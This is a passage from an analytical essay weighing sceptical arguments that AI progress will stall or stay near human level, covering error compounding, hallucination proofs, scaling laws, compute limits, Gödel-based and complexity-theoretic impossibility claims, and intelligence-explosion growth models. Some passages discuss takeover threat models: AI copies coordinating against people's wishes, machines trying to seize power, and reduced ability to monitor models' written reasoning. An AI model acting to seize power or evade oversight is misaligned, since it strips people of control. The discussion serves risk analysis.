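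The most direct answer to LeCun is to correct errors as they happen. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks it takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a language model that saw only the current position, and asked for more answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

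*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99 percent and the winning move must lead by four votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves, and the system solves the whole puzzle about 99 percent of the time. The system did solve it without an error, using fairly small models.

This worked partly because the puzzle suited the method. The researchers knew in advance what counted as a step, and voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model has learned a false fact, voting among its copies will not correct it. Voting did little in Sinha and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they did not split the work into single steps. Nobody knows how much of an ordinary research project or cyberattack can be split into steps as neatly as the Towers of Hanoi.

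It is hard to tell from data on realistic tasks which picture is right. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates time horizons by plotting success rates on software tasks against task length. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that models run a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. He withdrew the suggestion in February 2026 and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), with *λ* setting the overall scale. The risk is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task proceeds when *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

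A falling risk helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones that need high reliability. If a model completes half of all ten-hour tasks, a constant risk would make it 99 percent reliable on tasks of almost nine minutes. With *k* at 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord warns that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times longer, so estimates of how far these models are from near-perfect reliability are mostly guesses.

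Even the apparent fall in risk during a task may be an illusion. Suppose that half of all tasks suit a model and half don't, and that the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. Among longer tasks the model succeeds only on the suitable ones, so its average success rate drops more and more slowly, as though the risk were falling. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish these explanations, but that repeated attempts at the same task can under certain assumptions. Zhao notes that the data cannot verify those assumptions. In one release of METR's data, the repeated attempts are evidence against a falling risk for all five of the leading models. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. LeCun's conclusion still does not follow, because time horizons can lengthen however the risk changes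 during a task.

### Falsehoods that training cannot remove

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Several papers prove, under different definitions of hallucination, that some of it is unavoidable. People often cite these papers as proof that the technology can only improve so far.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct answer to every question. It then uses learning theory to show that no model can learn every function that a computer could calculate. Such proofs use diagonalisation, which starts by numbering all the possible models and all the possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2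 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once.

The trick is valid, but it applies to any computer program. It also doesn't show whether anybody would ask the questions on which a model fails, or how often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have almost no chance of being asked one of them.

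Xu and colleagues also consider models that can do only a limited amount of computation per answer. Such models must fail on problems that need more, which is closer to a practical limit. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from Xu and colleagues' theorems that a model cannot eliminate hallucinations by internal means alone, such as step-by-step reasoning, and needs outside aids such as a search engine or a human checker. Developers already supply many of these aids, so a forecast about AI has to cover the model together with its tools.

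*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that can't tell a true birthday from a false one will often give a false one if it has to name a date. Arbitrary facts like birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

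The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular network design, so LeCun's proposed replacement would not avoid its conclusion merely by predicting something else. But the proof assumes that the model answers, and a model that said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Their theorem mostly concerns the recall of obscure facts, and a system could be bad at that and still very good at finding flaws in software.

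An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala uses the word "hallucination" even more strangely. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework has no notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. A lower bound on hallucination in this sense therefore does not limit what a model can discover.

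More generally, an error rate above zero limits what a system can do only when errors are serious and hard to detect. Mathematicians often make mistakes but catch most of them before publication. If a model has only a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, but a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or 0.7 percent. The same calculation that counted against the model in LeCun's argument works in its favour here. Repeated attempts work well for formal proofs and for breaking into computer systems, where success is usually obvious, but poorly for designing a new drug, where a check can take years.

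### Diminishing returns from scaling

The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 13.5 percent on (geometric) average, the loss is 2, and if it gives 36.8 percent, the loss is 1. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell smoothly as training compute grew, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05:

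loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2^20). If the price per calculation stayed the same, a $100 million training run would become a $100 trillion one, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy.

Later work did not improve the outlook much. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, so balancing the two better could produce better models with the same compute. Their formula also included a minimum loss, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write next, and a model near that minimum could never halve its loss, however much compute and data developers used.

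Marcus adds that nothing guarantees even this slow improvement will last. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law ran out. He saw signs that the trend was already fading in Meta's Llama 4, which he said did worse than the scaling trend predicted, and in OpenAI's GPT-5, which he found only okay.

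He is right that no theory guarantees the trend. But two disappointing models are weak evidence that it has ended, because a company can also make a poor model through bad decisions. Loss is also an odd measure of ability, because it averages over all tokens, and most of them are easy words that a much weaker model would also get right. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which the loss on the 9 percent of tokens that depended on distant context predicted performance on other tasks almost perfectly, while the loss on the remaining 91 percent predicted almost nothing. A large improvement on the important tokens can therefore change the average loss only slightly.

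Sinha and colleagues use their formula for task length to answer the argument from diminishing returns. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every year, its accuracy per step rises from 98.9 to 99.5 to 99.7 percent, which looks like a plateau on short tests.

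This reply explains why a small gain in accuracy is valuable, but not how to get one. If the error rate per step fell as slowly as Kaplan's loss, cutting it tenfold would take 10^20 times more compute, and the compounding would never begin. For the reply to hold, errors on useful steps have to fall much faster than the average loss. They apparently did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, since larger models from the same family kept the running total correct for far more turns. But the experiment included at most four sizes from any family, and Sinha and colleagues did not try to derive a law.

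Developers have found ways to improve models that Kaplan's law does not describe. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy. Reinforcement learning taught models to write out long chains of reasoning. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's V3 model could not carry out even four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, a version trained to reason, carried out over 100.

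Longer reasoning also answers another of LeCun's objections. He told Lex Fridman that a language model's reasoning is primitive because it uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He also noted that the total computation is proportional to the length of the answer. A reasoning model therefore uses more computation on hard problems by writing thousands of tokens of working for them and very few for easy ones. Reasoning models are still autoregressive, whereas LeCun expected that systems would soon plan their answers using a design "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models.

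These new routes may also have diminishing returns. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly because it used little compute at first, but they can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their chips. Longer reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, seems to weigh this about right. In remarks to the Guardian quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, he saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" but called a stall "a minority scenario".

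### Text, chips, power and money

Even if scaling keeps working, developers could run out of the inputs it needs. Text is the scarcest in one sense, because developers can't have more of it manufactured. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. LeCun puts the training data of a large model at roughly 30 trillion words, or around 40 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's report of his debate with the physicist Adam Brown. That would leave about seven times as much text unused.

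Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that the best amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so seven and a half times more text would support about 56 times more compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in two and a half years. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text, which would make the supply last about four years in total.

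A shortage of text is a real limit on the original training method, but developers have several ways around it. They can train on images and video, buy private text, or have models write new text. A model trained on its own mistakes may repeat them, however. That risk is small for proofs and code, where a program can throw out wrong answers, but much larger in history or business strategy. A shortage of text would therefore tend to make progress uneven, with programming and mathematics continuing to improve after other subjects had slowed. This would do little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, which depend on programming skill.

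Chips and electricity limit the growth of compute more directly. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that by 2030 a developer could probably do a training run about ten thousand times larger than GPT-4's, and projects that power and chip production will be the tightest limits. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. The JP Morgan projection of 122 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by 2030 is about twenty times that, although the capacity would be spread over many companies and most would presumably serve customers.

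Chip production is hard to increase quickly. One company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and a new factory takes years to build. If chip supply limited the growth of training compute to twofold a year, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years, instead of 2.9 at fivefold growth. A war over Taiwan could slow growth far more. But a chip shortage or a war would have an effect like the loss of investment in the earlier table, where better algorithms made up for much of the missing compute.

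These limits could also strengthen the financial argument. Landymore reports that Morgan Stanley expects spending on data centres to reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. The analyst Benedict Evans notes that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year, and calls the AI figures large but "not an impossible amount of money". But oil companies know roughly what they will get for their money, while many AI investors are paying for advances that nobody has made yet. Bengio warned that a technical wall could cause a financial crash for this reason. A technical stall and a loss of funding could then reinforce each other, which makes a long slowdown more likely than either argument alone suggests.

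### World models and learning from experience

LeCun's deeper objection is that language models learn from the wrong material. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the largest language models train on. From this the child learns that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist. LeCun told Fridman that most such knowledge never appears in text, because people don't bother to write down what everybody knows.

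LeCun thinks present methods lack a world model, an internal picture of a situation that lets a system predict what will happen if it acts. He says that attempts to learn about the world from video by predicting every pixel failed for years. A film of a street contains thousands of moving leaves, and a model that tries to predict each one wastes capacity on details that nobody could foresee. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into a more abstract description and predicts only that. It might predict that a car will turn left and ignore the leaves.

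Marcus makes the related complaint that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training, a weakness he first described in 1998. He also says that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model has only one. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic used in ordinary computer programs. His favourite existing AI is AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts the structure of molecules.

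Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that models were strong at code and mathematics but still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Unlike a new employee, who gradually gets better at a job, a language model normally stops learning when its training ends and can only consult notes from earlier work.

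Brown replied to LeCun that simple training can produce complex abilities, much as evolution produced complex animals by rewarding reproduction. He pointed to models that solved Olympiad mathematics problems absent from their training data, and saw no sign that improvement was levelling off. If it holds up, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz credits partly to Claude is a much stronger example, and would remove real breakthroughs from Vinyals's list within months of his making it. Marcus can still say that mathematics is a special case because a program can check the answers. His general claim is hard to test because training now covers so much that few people outside the companies know what it leaves out.

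How much protection a stall would offer also depends on which abilities are missing. LeCun has pointed out that no robot can clear a dinner table. A machine that can't do such tasks will not run a factory alone, but it doesn't need physical intuition to find a security flaw in a bank's software. A stall would offer more protection if systems lacked planning and learning from experience, because these would be much more useful to a dangerous system than physical intuition.

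Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about all of it, dangerous capability would then need a new method, and both men expect better methods. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how LeCun left Meta after twelve years and started a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. If he succeeds, the limit he describes will no longer apply. In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for the company while warning of a "big bubble explosion" at the existing laboratories, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026).

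LeCun does not think that this would be dangerous. An October headline read *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). But his reason for not fearing present models is that they cannot really plan, and he wants to add planning. For the later systems, he relies instead on building in fixed goals and guardrails that prevent certain actions. That is a safety proposal, and somebody would have to make it work and test it before anyone relied on it.

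If language models stalled while companies went on building data centres, the inventor of a better method would have an enormous amount of compute to run it on, and could advance much faster than developers did in the 2010s. Some existing safety work might not carry over to the new method. Researchers can currently look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. In the design LeCun described to Fridman, the system would think in an abstract internal form and turn only the result into words, so researchers would have much less to read.

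## The case that no machine can surpass human intelligence

LeCun and Marcus think a better method could do what language models can't. Some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists think no method could, which would make the limit permanent. Several of them argue that a machine could never match people. Others accept that it might, but think it could not surpass them by much.

### Gödel's theorem

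A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer could list its theorems one after another. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* proved *G*, it would contradict itself. Since *F* is consistent, it never proves *G*, so *G* is true.

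The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It has three premises:

1. A computer that proves mathematical statements is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.

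If all three hold, no such computer is equivalent to the mathematician.

Most critics attack the third premise. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician can prove only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. That may be easy for a small textbook system, but it is probably hopeless for a system complicated enough to represent a human mathematician. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we can't know which machines we are.

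Alan Turing had already made a different objection in 1947. Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, and Turing saw no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. A program that guesses, checks and revises its conclusions, as mathematicians do, can assert its own Gödel sentence at the risk of being wrong.

Penrose thinks that mathematical insight comes from physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these processes occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states their theory requires would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation, but few neuroscientists have adopted the theory.

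### Skill that people cannot put into rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that AI programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, and that human skill doesn't work this way. A learner driver might follow the rule "keep a safe distance". But what counts as safe depends on the rain, the brakes and the vehicle ahead, and a rule for each of these would need further rules for when to apply it. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make certain things stand out as relevant, so an experienced driver can slow down without working through rules.

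Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, and the expert systems of the 1980s failed in much the way he described. But his first premise doesn't fit neural networks, because nobody writes their rules. They learn from examples, which is closer to his own account of how experts learn. In the 1992 edition of his book he accepted that networks avoid some of the problems he had described, but argued that they would not generalise from examples as people do unless they shared human needs and a human body. This claim is much weaker, because a network could generalise differently from people and still do a task better, as the best chess programs do.

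### Complex systems that nobody can model

The most ambitious recent argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, whose *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends their book's claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, is never in equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that nobody can obtain the model a computer would have to run.

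The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round:

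(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a typical gambler who keeps playing loses about 5 percent a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, gamblers have on average about 131 times their starting stake, because a few win enormous amounts, but the typical gambler has about half a percent of the starting stake.

Machine learning relies on averages too. A developer measures a model's average error on a sample of data to estimate its error in use. The estimate is reliable only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside any earlier distribution, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

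That is true, but a system can perform well without a guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds may drive well in Naples, though nothing guarantees it. The gambling example also shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling, since a one-line program describes the game completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such simple cases don't generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion then depends on the separate claim that nobody can obtain good enough models of those systems, and how good a model must be depends on the task. They count all of inanimate nature as complex, which includes the atmosphere, yet weather forecasts are useful several days ahead.

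They accept that partial models exist, and give language models as an example, but they rule out a model of the brain's total behaviour. A machine may not need one, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because most long questions that people type into a chatbot are new sequences. They presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they don't say how to measure it. They also concede that models still perform measurably, if more modestly, on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data.

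### Learning human behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program could think, but claims to prove that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe the situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be humanly appropriate in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

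Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

and she has to succeed with a probability of at least *δ*(*n*). Both *ε* and *δ* can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

The standard is extremely low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1 percent of the time might be enough. Dr Ingenia also has perfect data, access to any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

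van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It classes her problem as NP-hard, which means, on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept, that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of *n*. Small cases may be easy, but the hard ones soon need astronomical resources.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it to train a program on the labelled strings, then test that program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have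 to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They think building human abilities one at a time would not help, because if engineers could feasibly build the pieces and join them, they would have a feasible way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

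In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method has to learn human behaviour, but the proof trains it on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those strings. The theorem therefore applies only to a method that can learn *every* distribution that a fast program could generate, and Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no such method exists.

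He shows the flaw by putting a different task into the proof. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so the same reasoning would prove that no machine can learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The reasoning would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and he explains what a better proof would need. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. Networks designed for images, for example, treat a pattern in one corner of a picture like the same pattern in another, which makes photographs much easier to learn. Finding one unlearnable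 human behaviour would not be enough. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, no program can learn to predict the output, but nobody would conclude that AGI is impossible.

The theorem's low standard also weakens van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it, since a system only has to do better than chance. Almost none of the possible twenty-word strings sensibly answers a question about boiling eggs, yet chatbots usually produce one that does. Rigorous tests do find errors that no person would make, but these show that the systems are unlike people, not that they do no better than chance.

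### The brain as an existing example

The usual reply to all these arguments is that general intelligence already exists in a physical object, the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts. Evolution produced it without any understanding, so no law of nature prevents matter from thinking, and people might learn to make another object that thinks.

Landgrebe and Smith examine a stricter version of this argument, based on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. They object, fairly, that the principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody could ever obtain the necessary information, which would include the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles and a description of everything around them. They also argue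 that an exact simulation would only reproduce one history of one brain and would not predict an open world.

The problem of information rules out copying a particular brain atom by atom, but nobody needs such a copy. Evolution produced the human brain without copying an earlier one. The last objection would also apply to living people, since each has one brain with one history, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond well to situations for which nothing prepared them. A simulation that did as well as a living engineer would have all the intelligence in dispute.

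Penrose's position is easier to defend, because he agrees that the brain is physical and denies only that a computer can imitate it. If he is right, engineers would need a device that uses the same unknown physics as the brain. Building one would probably take much longer but would not be impossible.

The brain's existence doesn't show what resources a machine version would need. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10^14 operations per second from Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Nick Bostrom. A leading AI chip now does roughly 10^15 calculations per second, although the units aren't strictly comparable. By either estimate, companies have had enough hardware for years, so they must be missing something else, or the estimates are far too low.

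It also gives nobody a method. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people. Studying the brain may not provide a shortcut. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain conditions complexity could make it impossible to explain the mind in terms of its physical parts, even if the mind is nothing more than those parts. This would matter less for machine learning, where developers routinely build systems they can't explain.

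The example of the brain also doesn't show when a machine will match it. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They accept that a thinking program is possible, so the example doesn't refute them. But it does make inductive bias more important, because children become human-like from very limited data with the help of a brain that evolution had already shaped for the purpose. Whether engineers can find biases that work as well is an empirical question.

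### Whether human ability is the ceiling

Deutsch used his principle to argue that AGI must be possible. But he also thinks there will never be a superintelligence, because people are already universal reasoners. In his view, people can understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and memory. A computer could at best speed up the work of testing and refining theories.

Universality in this sense doesn't account for speed. With enough paper, a patient person could carry out every step of a chess program by hand. But if the program examines 50 million positions a second and the person manages one, a second of the program's work would take the person about 19 months. The two are equal in principle, but the person would lose every game played with a clock. Deutsch also suggests that our ability to deal with change will grow with the speed of change. It may, but universality doesn't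 ensure it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that people could go on improving forever. For example, any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so no such method can improve on it by more than a few percent. This is a good argument against unlimited improvement, but it doesn't put the limit at the human level, since a person sorting a million cards by hand would be far from that limit.

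Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention Anderson, who argues that the unpredictability of the world limits how much intelligence is useful. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately then extends the forecast by only about 20 days, the time errors take to double ten times. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. The argument is convincing for weather, and perhaps for elections and wars, but it has little bearing on finding flaws in software, which stays the same while someone studies it. Even in an unpredictable setting, a system that reacts within seconds can often manage without a forecast.

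Francis Heylighen, who studies collective intelligence, argues that societies always outmatch single minds. He thinks no lone computer will become superintelligent, but a "global brain" made of everyone on Earth and their machines could. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that nothing confines an AI to one computer. Many AI systems could form their own society, or become the largest part of Heylighen's global brain and act against the wishes of the people in it. Heylighen's argument is therefore more about what form a superintelligence would take than about whether one is possible.

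### Speed, copies and coordination

Sotala and Yampolskiy give a more general reply, which holds even if no machine ever has a better idea than the best human. Other things being equal, an AI that thought only twice as fast as a person would beat that person at any intellectual task with a deadline, which in their view includes persuasion and other social tasks. It could also use the extra time to study and practise. Developers can copy an AI whenever they have the hardware, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Copies of one design might also coordinate better than people, since they would have less reason to misunderstand or distrust each other.

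These advantages multiply. In an invented example, a company runs 20,000 copies of a human-level system at five times human speed. If the copies work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they do as much thinking as 420,000 full-time employees. A government with that many competent analysts and programmers would be formidable even if none of them were geniuses.

The total exaggerates what the copies could achieve, because some work has to happen in sequence and laboratory experiments don't run faster when the scientist thinks faster. Copies also tend to share the same blind spots, so 20,000 of them may check each other's work less well than 20 people with different training. And the assumption that they would coordinate well is a guess about systems that didn't exist when Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote. Still, none of this reduces the copies to the power of one person, and anyone who argues that a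 human-level limit would make AI safe needs to show that something does.

Their reply assumes that human-level systems will arrive. It works against Deutsch, McDermott, Anderson and Heylighen, but Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and colleagues would reject that assumption.

### Which arguments would rule out danger

If Lucas and Penrose are right, a machine would lack a particular kind of mathematical insight, but it wouldn't need that insight to design a virus or take over a power station's computers. AI has also made progress in mathematics without anyone settling whether they are right. Dreyfus's later argument would rule out a machine with human common sense. That limit could protect us from some schemes that depend on understanding people, though a persuasive system can learn what works on people without sharing their needs.

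Even if the Ingenia Theorem were repaired, it would rule out only machines that behave like people. A criminal who wants a program to break into banks doesn't need it to behave like a person, even while it is breaking in. A powerful system unlike people might be harder to supervise, because its mistakes would be harder to anticipate.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would offer the most protection. Any machine that tried to take power from people would face years of improvised resistance, and they think no machine can handle that kind of novelty. If they are right, the fear of losing control to AI is mostly misplaced. But they also say language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. A hostile government's hackers could review it too, so misuse would remain possible even if Landgrebe and Smith are right.

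The arguments for a human-level ceiling, if correct, would rule out the most extreme scenarios, in which one system outthinks everybody. AI could still be dangerous unless the ceiling were much lower.

An argument that no machine can surpass human intelligence should lower someone's estimate of the risk from AI only as far as they trust the argument. Someone who is 90 percent sure that Landgrebe and Smith are right, and who would otherwise put the chance of losing control to AI at 20 percent, should still put it at about 2 percent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy observe that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. This is a reason to be modest about all such arguments, though it doesn't refute any particular one.

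## The case that self-improvement and its effects will be limited

Many sceptics expect AI to overtake people at one task after another, and don't claim that machine intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. But they doubt that this will happen suddenly, or that the most intelligent system will end up in charge.

The mathematician I. J. Good started this argument in 1965, when he wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Better AI can do more research, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

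### When self-improvement speeds up

Economists compare the two effects with a number, *r*, unrelated to the *r* in the earlier inequality. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. Quality here means efficiency, so it doubles when software reaches the same performance with half the compute.

While people do the research, *r* just tells a company how much progress it gets for its money. It matters more once AI does the research, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. In a simple version of the model, the yearly improvement in quality *A* is proportional to research effort raised to the power *r*. If AI supplies all the effort, effort is proportional to *A*, and so

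growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^*r* / *A* = *A*^(*r* − 1)

Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*r* − 1), which is about 1.32 if *r* is 1.4 and about 0.81 if *r* is 0.7. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| Doubling of quality | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
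| Fifth | 4 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Tenth | 1 month | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 3.9 years | 10 years | 30 years |

If quality depends on all the research ever done, the multipliers become 1.22 and 0.74, but the dividing line is still at 1.

The doublings in the first column get so short that, taken literally, infinitely many of them would fit into about four years, which is absurd. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time it takes to go once around the loop, called the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. A developer who needs weeks to train and test each new model won't meet that condition. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and that would still be alarming.

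The last column shows that with *r* at 0.7, software efficiency still doubles ten times within 30 years, without any extra chips. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If *r* is below 1, self-improvement would slow down, but it could still improve software greatly, so a low *r* is less reassuring than sceptics sometimes suggest.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

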